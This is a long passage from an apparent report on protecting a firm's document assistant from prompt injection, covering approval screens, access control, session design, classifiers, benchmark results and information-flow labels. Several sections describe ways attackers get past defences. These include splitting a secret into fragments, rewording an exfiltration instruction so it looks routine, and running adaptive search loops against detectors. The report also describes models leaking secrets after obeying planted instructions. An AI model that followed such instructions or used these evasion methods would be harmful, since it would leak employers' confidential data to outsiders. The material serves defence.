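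The person approving a request needs to see exactly what will be sent. For an email, the screen should show every recipient's full address, the complete text and any attachments. For a web request, it should show the whole address, with encoded parts decoded, and the final destination after any redirect. Ordinary software should take these details from the request itself, because a model following a planted instruction may describe the request falsely, and Lan and colleagues doubt that users can tell whether a request described as "connectivity verification" is legitimate.

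OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a feature called Safe Url that partly follows this approach. If Safe Url detects that ChatGPT would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

Each approval should cover one request that can't be changed afterward, because the model might otherwise alter a harmless draft after an employee approves it. McKerchar suggests a unique code for each request, or a passkey that releases the credential needed for that request only. A series of approved requests can still leak a secret. When Lan and colleagues instructed their model to split a secret into four-character fragments, each fragment could pass for routine data. The approval screen should therefore also show what the assistant has already sent to the same destination.

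Even a good screen does little good if people do not read it, and the available evidence, which comes from programming, is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But Anthropic also reports a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked, partway through a session, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Willison recounts that only 13.6 per cent refused. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests, about 5 per cent refused.

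Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval requests with an automated classifier, so independent replication would be valuable. Paid testers may also be less careful than employees handling their own firm's data, and the testers were judging dangerous commands rather than suspicious letters. Still, if employees performed as badly as the testers, they would approve about 86 of every 100 malicious requests, which is too many for a firm to rely on approval as its main protection.

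Frequent approval requests appear to make people less careful. OpenAI's reason for avoiding overly strict lists of sites is that constant warnings can train people to click without thinking. McKerchar recommends automatic approval for safe, frequent actions and human approval for rare, irreversible ones. The firm could block remote images and unknown addresses and ask employees to approve only mail to suppliers. Microsoft describes such an arrangement in Outlook, where Copilot drafts a message but the user has to approve the text and send it.

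### What current products switch off

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the broadest of these product settings. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise and similar plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The optional setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live browsing requests leave OpenAI's network, and it disables Deep Research and Agent Mode. ChatGPT also cannot download files for analysis, may not display images in its answers, and cannot give network access to code it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

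According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, the mode leaves several features unchanged, including memory, file uploads, conversation sharing and network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Connected apps matter more for a document assistant. The mode does not automatically disable them in workspaces that a firm manages, where administrators decide which apps and actions to allow.

OpenAI advises against enabling any untrusted app, and against write actions whose effects an attacker might be able to see. It advises caution when reading from trusted apps and from indexes that administrators manage. To approximate Version 3, the firm could assign employees to a Lockdown Mode role and allow only read actions on its own file store. It would need to check memory and sharing separately.

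Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its controls are deterministic and do not depend on an AI model's judgement. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI does not guarantee the mode's protection and mentions enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features as remaining risks. It thinks most users do not need the mode, but a firm whose assistant reads confidential memos alongside suppliers' contracts has good reason to use it.

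Microsoft's published defences close particular channels by blocking a known leak through Markdown images and preventing the generation of certain untrusted links. For Gemini, the security company Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that its software identifies external images and "will not render them", but that statement does not cover links that a user clicks. Checkmarx also reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing a zero-click leak in Copilot Chat because it did not consider the leak a vulnerability. Customers therefore need to check each product separately, even products from the same vendor.

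If a firm mainly wants answers from its assistant, closing the outbound channels only means that employees have to do some work by hand. The firm loses much more if it wants the assistant to contact suppliers about late deliveries overnight, when nobody is available to approve its messages. McKerchar reports that pilot projects have failed because tight restrictions made the agents ineffective.

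## The view that the assistant should read less

An assistant that follows up on late deliveries overnight has to read suppliers' messages and reply to them, so the firm cannot block outside content or turn off the assistant's email. The firm can still limit how much private material the assistant can open while it does this work.

The argument for limiting what the assistant can read is that the limit still works when the other defenses fail. The author filter may miss a supplier's contract, the model may obey an instruction inside it, and data may leave through a channel nobody thought of, but the supplier still gets only what the assistant could read. Ordinary software enforces this limit, as it does a closed channel. Access control also helps when there is no attacker. An employee who asks an innocent question can be shown a colleague's salary. An author rule wouldn't prevent that because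 staff wrote the document, and a locked-down mail server wouldn't because the document never leaves the firm.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's advice to reduce both the risk and the impact of prompt injection, and to reconsider using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC's guidance includes controlling which internal systems an AI component can access.

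### Whose rights the search uses

The simplest way to build an assistant is to give it a service account (an account that belongs to a program) with permission to open every file. The software then searches with those rights no matter who is asking. If a post room clerk asks whether any jobs are at risk, the software can find the redundancy plan in a personnel folder that the clerk cannot open and add it to the prompt, and the model answers from it.

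Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more rights than the person it acts for, and it uses its own where it should use that person's. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the ways RAG systems leak private data and cites the 2024 case of ConfusedPilot, in which Copilot exposed text from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

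Telling the model to withhold information from some employees is a poor substitute for a permission check. In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) attacked test assistants in which everyone searched the same index and no software checked permissions. Their attack program could only ask questions, each of which combined an ordinary query with a command to reproduce the retrieved text. It used the answers to estimate which topics it had not yet covered, then asked about those. With 250 questions to an assistant that held medical records, it extracted 574 different passages. That assistant ran on Llama 2, a model from 2023, and a current model might refuse more of these commands. With a permission check, refusals would matter much less, because even if the model obeyed the command, an employee would receive only passages from files they could already open.

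Instead of using a service account, an assistant can search with the permissions of the employee who asks. Microsoft states that Copilot runs every prompt in the security context of the user who initiates it, so an item's contents can appear in an answer only if that user has permission to open the item.

A firm that builds its own assistant has to tell the search service who is asking. AWS's *Document-level access controls*, the documentation for a retrieval service from Amazon's cloud business, describes a setup in which the application passes on the employee's email address. The service then works out the employee's groups from permission data it has copied from SharePoint. Microsoft says Azure AI Search, its service for developers, offers several methods. In one, the application writes the name of a user or group into a filter. In another, the service uses the identity behind the login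 token sent with the query. A name or an address is only as reliable as the application that supplies it. If developers let the model write the filter, a planted instruction could make it enter the managing director's name, so ordinary code should write the filter instead.

Even then, an account with broad access may remain, because the program that builds the index has to read every file it indexes. Microsoft lets administrators restrict that program to chosen sites, so the firm can keep the personnel site out of the index.

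### Filtering before or after the search

The software can apply the clerk's permissions before it ranks the documents or afterwards, and the order affects how good the answers are. Say that the retriever returns ten documents and the clerk may open 20 per cent of the corpus, or 10,000 of the firm's 50,000 files. Assume for simplicity that permission is independent of rank, so a document near the top of the list is no more likely to be open to the clerk than any other. If the software searches everything and then removes what the clerk may not open, the average number left is

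k × p = 10 × 0.2 = 2,

where k is the number of documents retrieved and p is the share the clerk may open. The chance that none is left is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The assistant would then have nothing to answer from, although the clerk could open 10,000 files. If the software filters first, it ranks only those 10,000 and returns the best ten.

Retrieving more candidates only partly makes up for filtering late. With 50 candidates, ten pass the filter on average, but about 44 per cent of the time fewer than ten do.

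How many of the matching files a user may open depends on the subject. A buyer's questions about suppliers mostly match purchasing files, which the buyer may open, so a filter applied after the search would remove few results. If a clerk asked about redundancies, the same filter would remove nearly all of them. A clerk who sees two results instead of the usual ten can guess that the firm has other documents on the subject.

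Filtering first often relies on a copy of the permissions stored with the index, and that copy may be out of date. Amazon Quick, a workplace assistant, therefore checks permissions twice. According to AWS, it first searches using the permissions copied from SharePoint at the last crawl, then checks each candidate document against the employee's current rights. The second check catches employees who have lost access since the crawl. Someone who has just gained access may have to wait for the next crawl, because the first filter has already dropped the document, but the only harm is a missed answer. Administrators have to decide on this control when they create the knowledge base, since AWS does not let them change it later.

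### Permissions that are out of date

Without a live check, permission changes take effect late. If the software copies permissions once a night, someone who leaves the personnel department at nine in the morning can keep retrieving salary files all day. Microsoft says Azure AI Search enforces SharePoint permissions as soon as it has synchronised them with the index. It also says the service applies sensitivity labels as they stood when the indexing program last ran, so a file labelled confidential at noon may stay searchable until the next run. The firm can shorten the delay by updating the index whenever somebody changes jobs or leaves.

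The copied permissions can also be incomplete. Azure AI Search supports up to 1,000 permission entries for each SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that the service may not enforce entries beyond that number. Since one entry can cover a whole group, a firm that grants access to groups will rarely reach the limit, but one that has added employees individually for years might.

The software also needs a rule for when it cannot check at all. If Azure AI Search cannot evaluate the labels, it returns an error and no results. Employees will find this annoying during an outage, but unfiltered results would be worse. For now, developers also have to choose between label checks and permission filters, because the service does not support using them together.

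### Files that too many people can open

A permission filter enforces a firm's permissions even when they are set wrongly. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch from December 2026 in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file and tells her that her job ends in February. The employee is fictional, but Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury gave no count, and Zenity sells software that polices such agents. Microsoft, which has less reason to exaggerate the problem, also calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies that introduce Copilot.

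Permission mistakes often predate the assistant. Someone shares a site with the whole company, creates a public link or adds a department to a group, and nobody reviews the decision. 楊 (2026) writes in *網傳Copilot提前洩漏裁員名單雖是玩笑，資安專家警告：AI洩密風險真實存在* that permission settings have built up over five to fifteen years in the SharePoint systems of most of the largest US companies.

For a long time the files were safe because they were hard to find. Bargury argues that engineers designed permission systems for humans and assumed that enough friction would deter the curious. An assistant removes that friction. If 1 per cent of the example firm's 45,000 staff documents were open to everyone by mistake, an employee browsing through folders might never come across any of the 450, but an assistant's retriever compares the employee's question with all of them and puts the most relevant first.

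### Labels, restricted sites and a fault in Copilot

Correcting years of permissions is slow. In the meantime, administrators can stop the assistant from reading files that employees can still open. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. The label rule, which a firm can also use to exclude received files, applies to individual files and messages. Restricting a site is quicker because nobody has to label its contents, but it hides harmless documents along with sensitive ones. A change to a label rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

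When Copilot cites a blocked file, the file's title can still reveal information. In the sketch, the employee would have learned a good deal just from seeing a citation to "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share".

Other data loss prevention rules check what the employee types. For example, if a prompt contains a credit card number, a rule can stop Copilot from answering or from running a web search. Microsoft lets firms define their own types of sensitive information, but these rules check only the typed text, so they would not detect a secret in a retrieved passage.

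Early in 2026 the label rule failed, and Copilot Chat summarised messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders in its answers despite their confidential labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which attributes the failure to a "code issue".

Microsoft dated the fault to 21 January. The Stack, citing Microsoft's alerts, reports that engineers began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem on 3 February. They were still monitoring the rollout on 19 February. The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the day customers first complained or the day an update broke the rule. If it was the day of the first complaint, the fault may be older.

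Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the user had written the messages concerned. NHS England's support dashboard had carried a notice about the fault. NHS England also said that the messages stayed visible only to their authors, according to a BBC report cited in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026). When Knutsson reported on the fault in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations it affected.

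So the label rule failed even though the underlying permission check worked. This made little difference to employees asking about their own mail. But if someone had attacked Copilot during those weeks, a planted instruction could have directed it to confidential messages that administrators believed they had excluded. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether Copilot had sent any data out of an organisation.

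A firm can look for such failures itself. Office 365 IT Pros tested the repaired rule by sending a labelled message about an invented project and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. An administrator could repeat this test in every mail folder whenever the vendor updates the product.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

Failures like this one support Bargury's view that firms should not rely on restriction. In remarks reported by People Matters, he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to Whac-a-Mole, because agents use employees' computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them access to. He recommends that firms assume agents will find sensitive data, and concentrate on detection and fast reaction.

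But detection often comes too late. A clerk who has read the redundancy plan cannot forget it, and a web request can send a price to the supplier's server before anyone looks at an alert. Bargury's reasoning also applies better to an agent that operates an employee's computer than to a document assistant that can reach files only through a filtered search.

Monitoring is more useful as a way of finding bad permissions. A log of which files the assistant retrieved for whom lets administrators start with the mistakes that actually expose something. The log may also show a session that suddenly opens 300 files, even if the employee is allowed to open each one. Bargury himself calls for defence in depth, so he and the advocates of access control disagree mainly about what a firm should do first. Correcting the worst permissions seems the better start, because it prevents the exposure.

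### What correct permissions do not stop

An injected instruction runs with the victim's rights, so even perfect permissions do not stop it. In the Version 4 leak, a purchasing manager is allowed to open both the malicious contract and the internal memo, so the price leaks without any permission check failing.

Attacks on Copilot have worked in the same way. In ReLeak, as 楊 describes it, instructions in an email took effect when the user made an ordinary request. Playtech's *Vulnerabilitate gravă în Microsoft Copilot* reports that SearchLeak could reach whatever the employee had permission to open.

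When the assistant searches under the employee's identity, the clerk cannot use it to exercise the service account's rights. The supplier can still use it to exercise the manager's rights, because the model cannot reliably distinguish the manager's instructions from the supplier's. David C therefore describes prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

Permissions reduce the damage. If the manager may open 10,000 of the 50,000 files, a planted instruction that makes the model run its own searches can reach only those 10,000. Permissions also limit who encounters the instruction, since a contract that only the purchasing department may open never enters anyone else's session. However, employees who may open a supplier's contract can usually also open internal memos about that supplier. So the manager's permissions may keep salaries and medical notes from the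 supplier but still expose the price information it most wants.

An attacker who uses email can choose the victim. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros warns that a successful injection against executives could have serious consequences, because Copilot can access everything in Microsoft 365 that they can.

### Separate sessions and the one-way switch

A firm can give the assistant fewer rights than the employee by limiting each session to one task. When the purchasing manager starts work on a supplier, the software might open only the 60 files about that supplier and keep the manager's other 9,940 closed. The set of files the assistant can read, R, is then

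R = U ∩ T,

where U is the set the user may open and T is the set the task needs. The employee or a fixed program has to choose T before the model reads any outside content, because a planted instruction could otherwise make the model ask for more.

Sessions can also keep the open internet apart from private files. The drawback of starting a new session is that it lacks everything useful the assistant found in the last one. The change of configuration that Meta allows within a session, which it calls a one-way switch, avoids this. Suppose the manager wants to know whether the supplier's prices are in line with the market:

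1. The session starts in an AC configuration. The assistant searches the web for published prices and has no access to the firm's files.
2. The software disables every outbound channel and every tool that can change anything, and keeps them disabled until the session ends.
3. The software then opens the firm's files. The assistant, now in an AB configuration, compares the prices and answers in plain text.

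A web page read in the first step may contain an instruction to send out private data. The model can make web requests during that step, but it has no private data yet. The instruction is still in the context window when the model has the data in the third step, but by then the model can no longer send anything out. Reversing the order would be unsafe, because the text of the firm's files would already be in the context window when a malicious page arrived, and the model could send it out in a web request.

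Meta doesn't explain in detail how to make the switch safely, and tells developers to make sure that no attack can complete the chain from A through B to C. Developers could easily overlook parts of that chain. The manager's first question might mention the price the firm now pays, which would put private data in the session before the switch, so the manager would do better to leave it out. Meta's hypothetical web research assistant can also hold private information from the initial prompt, and Meta suggests telling users how their data might be shared. A message the model scheduled during the first step, or a program it started, could also send data after the switch unless the software cancels it. If the manager then wants to write to the supplier, they need a new session and text they have written themselves, because restoring mail in the old session would give the assistant all three properties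 at once.

The switch does not suit the assistant that chases late deliveries, which has to read a supplier's message, look up the order and reply. A narrow choice of T protects the firm better. The software can start a new session for each supplier, with no memory of the others, and open only that supplier's order numbers and agreed delivery dates. A successful attack then gives the supplier only information it already has. This comes close to the principle David C passes on, since the assistant has few privileges beyond the supplier's own. The firm still has to restrict what the assistant can change, because a supplier that controlled the session could otherwise make the assistant accept a later delivery date on the firm's behalf.

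## The view that models and filters can resist injected instructions

The assistant that chases late deliveries would need none of these limits if planted instructions had no effect on it. The firm could run Version 4, which searches all 50,000 documents and can send mail and fetch pages, and nobody would have to sort files by author or approve messages at night. The other remedies all take away something useful to employees, while this one stops only the attacker's instruction, either because a filter catches it before it reaches the model or because the model ignores it and answers the employee's question. It would also help Version 3, where no data can leave but a contract can still distort an answer.

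Firms already accept a similar risk with their staff. A purchasing manager reads mail from suppliers, knows confidential prices and can write to anyone. The firm relies on the manager to recognise tricks. If a model recognised them at least as reliably, holding it to a stricter standard would be odd.

Newer models have become better at resisting injected instructions. In a browser test by Anthropic, attacks succeeded on 31.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and on 3.7 per cent against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. With extra safeguards switched on, none succeeded against Opus 5. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 the company's least prompt-injectable model yet. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

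### Filters, markers and training

A classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each retrieved passage, and the software withholds passages that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless documents. A strict classifier could flag a contract, for example, because it is full of sentences about what the supplier must do and send.

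Data marking leaves the passage in the prompt and labels it. Microsoft's spotlighting method uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest and directs the model to the trusted part. Prompt sandwiching repeats the employee's question after the retrieved text. David C says such marking can make injection harder and that even plain XML tags can help, but tags made no difference to the small model that Lan and colleagues tested.

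Developers can also train the model itself on many prompts in which the data contains a planted instruction, adjusting it to prefer the answer that ignores the instruction. StruQ and SecAlign are two published versions of this method.

A filter can also examine search results before they reach the model, taking into account how well each one matches the question. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, score each of the top 100 results as follows:

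s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir),

where r is the document's relevance to the question, a measures signs that someone has inflated its ranking (repeated keywords, for instance), and i is the likelihood that it contains instructions. The software learns b and the β weights from examples, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It skips every document above a threshold and goes down the list until ten have passed.

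Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on 300 questions about scientific abstracts, using planted pages built in four ways. With ordinary keyword search, a planted page reached the top ten results 94 per cent of the time without the filter and 16 per cent with it. Across three search methods, the filter reduced exposure by 83 to 84 per cent. It also withheld 0.59 to 0.65 per cent of harmless results, slightly more than the 0.5 per cent limit they used to set the threshold. If that rate held for the firm's top ten results and the errors were spread evenly across questions, about one question in 16 would lose a harmless passage.

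The planted pages were fixed in advance, so no attacker adapted to the filter. Zhou and colleagues also could not show that the filter prevented hijacks, because in a follow-up with two small models they confirmed no hijacks even without it. The ranking signal may help an internal assistant less than it did in their test, because a supplier's contract will appear without keyword tricks when someone asks about that supplier, and contracts repeat their own terms. With only the instruction signal, at the threshold Zhou and colleagues recorded, 42 per cent of planted pages got through.

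### Measured resistance in 2026

Anthropic publishes the results of injection tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Opus 5 covers coding, computer use and browsing. The coding and computer-use tests used attacks from Shade, a program that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, made by the security company Gray Swan. The browser test used attacks by professional testers. For models that reason before they answer, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

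| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

These are large improvements, and Anthropic gave the attackers more attempts than most real attackers would get. But the tests still limit what a firm can infer. Anthropic tested its own models, and in the coding test, Shade had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5. Even if no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be about 2 per cent of such scenarios. None of the tests used a document assistant that answers questions from a firm's contracts and memos.

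How well a model resists injected instructions depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, attackers who had 200 attempts got through 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Resistance also varies by model, and a new model is not always safer. In Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards, 29.7 per cent of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and fewer than 1 per cent against Sonnet 5.

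Differences between developers are just as large. On a Gray Swan benchmark of fixed attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm that can choose its model should ask for these figures, and again when the vendor replaces the model.

### Rewording an attack that fails

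A model may resist the attacks in a benchmark because it recognises their wording. Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this in *The Framing Gap* with an agent that held an invented secret and had to summarise a web page. The agent's policy allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted server. The page contained an instruction to send the secret elsewhere, and the agent's tools recorded what it tried to do without sending anything.

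In the first tests, which used ten kinds of openly worded attack, the stronger models did better. A small Llama model leaked the secret in 19.5 per cent of trials, GPT-4o mini in 10 per cent and GPT-4o in none. The next tests kept the attacker's goal and changed only the presentation, so that the leak looked like a routine part of the task or the attacker's server looked like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40 per cent of these trials overall, and in every trial with two of the wordings. Five of the six models tested showed a large gap of this kind between open and disguised attacks.

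Small changes in wording had a large effect. Five paraphrases of one successful approach had success rates from 0 to 100 per cent, averaging 52. An attacker who tried three of them would have succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new approaches, but none worked in 130 trials. An attacker who obtains one working page is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who starts from nothing.

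The secrecy policy made little difference. The reworded attacks succeeded in 31.9 per cent of trials with it and 38.1 per cent without it, and two runs of an identical test could differ by more than that gap. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model never treated the reworded instruction as a request to disclose a secret, so it did not refuse. A policy that also banned signing, encoding or passing on the secret "in any form" reduced the rate to zero. When they removed "in any form" but kept the list of banned actions, the rate rose to 48.8 per cent.

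GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the experiment gave the agent only one decision to make, so these rates do not apply to an assistant bought today. Rahman and Kim also tried three of the rewordings and one other attack on the ChatGPT product, and none of the 48 valid trials leaked the secret. They could not tell whether a filter, a stricter system prompt or a different model explained the result.

When GPT-4o mini was used as a separate detector, with the single task of deciding whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret, it caught all 80 reworded attacks and flagged no clean pages. The same model had leaked the secret in most of the reworded trials when it was doing the summarising. The detector's prompt described the behaviour it had to find, so its perfect score is an upper limit. Still, the result suggests that a firm should give the checking to a separate component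 rather than rely on the model that writes the answer.

### Attackers who study the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 published defences hold up against someone trying to get past them. They tested some against planted instructions and others against users who try to make a model break its rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that developers usually test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, although a real attacker can change the attack after seeing it fail.

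The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes a text, runs it against the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next text. In one version, a language model revises the most successful texts, and in another, reinforcement learning trains the model that writes them. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition.

In a standard test, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks, but both failed more than 95 per cent of the time against the adaptive search. Training models to resist injections did no better. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign, rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent, and the attack on StruQ succeeded in every case. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71 per cent of the time. On a subset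 of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded on every test.

Keeping part of the defence secret did not help much either. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the software treats the instruction as coming from the retrieved text. The search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of this method and 95 per cent with full knowledge, which allowed the attacks to behave differently in the two runs.

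Other researchers found the same pattern. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and the attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A supplier would rarely have either. The study shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary attackers do. It also predates the 2026 models. It is still a good reason to discount a low failure rate from any vendor that tested only fixed attacks. Anthropic accepts this criticism, cites the paper in its system card and reports adaptive tests as a result.

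### Two hundred attempts

An attacker can also succeed through persistence. Suppose that a filter misses 1 per cent of attempts and a supplier sends 200 variants of an instruction. If each variant passes or fails independently, the chance that at least one passes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

where p is the filter's miss rate and n is the number of variants. A filter that missed only 0.1 per cent would still let at least one variant through 18 per cent of the time. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the filter could miss no more than about one attempt in 20,000.

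Real attempts are not independent, so repeated attacks succeed less often than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. In Anthropic's coding test, 200 independent attempts with a success rate of 0.56 per cent would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so successes cluster in the easy ones. If all 200 variants relied on one trick, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of a breach would stay at 1 per cent.

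An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, as the adaptive attacks did. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the target system, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. A supplier who sends contracts to the firm will not see the filter's scores and may never learn whether anyone asked about the contract. But a supplier who guesses which product the firm uses could buy the same product, test the 200 variants on it, and send only the one that worked, so the firm's filter would have only one chance to stop it.

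The same document can also give an attacker several chances, because a model's answers vary from run to run. When Rahman and Kim repeated the same 160 trials, the secret leaked 51 times in one run and 64 in the other. A classifier normally returns the same score for the same text, so a planted instruction that passes the filter once will normally pass it again. Even if the instruction usually fails against the model, it may eventually succeed if employees often ask about that supplier.

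The comparison with employees is weakest here, because an injected instruction that works against one firm's assistant will probably work against every other assistant with the same model and filter, while a trick that deceives one purchasing manager may fail with the next.

### The NCSC's argument and the case for layers

Parameterised queries could end SQL injection because databases already process commands and data differently. Some processors can likewise tag memory by purpose, which blocks another old type of attack. David C argues that detection, training and data marking are all attempts to impose such a separation on a technology that lacks it.

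He also fears that firms now building language models into most of their software will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Better defaults followed a decade of break-ins. With language models, he warns, a complete fix may not follow.

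The argument is a strong reason to doubt any promise of complete protection, but it does not show that attacks must keep succeeding often. Attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, which suggests that developers can make successful attacks much rarer.

Defenders of filters reply that a filter need not be perfect if it is one layer among several. If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1 per cent. But if the same wordings get past both, the second layer adds almost nothing. Anthropic tries to keep the failures separate by having one safeguard inspect incoming text and another inspect outgoing actions. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more detectors did not stop their attacks, and Microsoft's classifier did not stop EchoLeak or ReLeak. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a useful but limited part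 of a defence because they block unsophisticated attacks.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a three-layer defence that screens the user's message, ranks instructions by source when assembling the prompt, and checks the answer before delivery. On 5,080 harmless and malicious samples, it reduced attack success from 71.4 to 11.3 per cent, 27.3 percentage points lower than the best single layer. It also wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of harmless samples. The tests used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, so the comparison between one layer and three is more informative than the rates themselves.

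For the example firm, the best second layer is one that works without recognising the attack. In Version 3, a resistant model makes a hijack less likely, and the closed channels keep the price from the supplier if one happens anyway. In Version 4, nothing contains the damage if the model and its filters fail. Current success rates may be acceptable for an assistant that reads only published product information, but they are a poor reason to give a single session outside contracts, confidential prices and unsupervised mail.

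Filters can also warn the firm that someone is attacking it. David C expects attackers to need practice and advises firms to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds. A filter that misses 1 per cent of 200 variants would flag about 198 of them. If somebody reads the alerts, the firm could block the supplier's documents after the first few.

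## The view that the system should track where each passage came from

Versions 2 and 3 both limit the damage when a model and its filters fail, but each applies one restriction to every question. Version 2 never reads a supplier's contract, even if the employee only wants an answer from it, and Version 3 never sends a message, even if everything it has read came from staff. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, sets restrictions separately for each action. Every passage carries labels for trust and secrecy, and a program outside the model checks them before the assistant does anything with consequences. One assistant could then search all 50,000 documents, behaving like Version 2 while its session held only staff text and like Version 3 once the session included a supplier's text.

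Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system in which a firm labels its data, the software passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and a policy engine (a program that applies fixed rules) allows each action, blocks it or asks a person. As with a closed channel, the protection does not depend on how well the model resists attack.

The firm sets the labels when it indexes its files, so it needs the same evidence of authorship as it would to exclude outside content. But excessive caution does much less harm here. If the software wrongly marks a staff memo as untrusted, employees still get answers from it, and only some later actions need approval. Under the exclusion rule, the assistant couldn't use the memo at all.

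### How labels combine

An answer takes the lowest trust and the highest secrecy of anything that influenced it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this combination with the symbol ⊔, called a join. For an answer to a question q from passages d₁ to dₖ,

ℓ(answer) = ℓ(q) ⊔ ℓ(d₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(dₖ),

where ℓ is the pair of labels. Suppose the purchasing manager asks what the firm pays a supplier, and the retriever returns the supplier's contract and the internal memo with the firm's highest price.

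| Text | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's question | Trusted | Public |
| The supplier's contract | Untrusted | Internal |
| The staff memo | Trusted | Confidential |
| The answer | Untrusted | Confidential |

The manager may open both files, so the software can show the answer as plain text. If the model then tries to put the price in a web address or an email to the supplier, the request breaks two of the engine's rules. The first permits an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and the contract, which is untrusted, influenced this one. The second lets data go only to people who may read it, and the supplier may not read the memo.

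A firm needs both rules because they cover different harms. The secrecy rule would not stop a planted instruction from deleting a file. The trust rule would not stop the assistant from sending the memo to an auditor who is not on the memo's list of readers, if an employee asked for this before any outside text entered the session. Some designs deliberately allow this, on the reasoning that the employee must have meant it.

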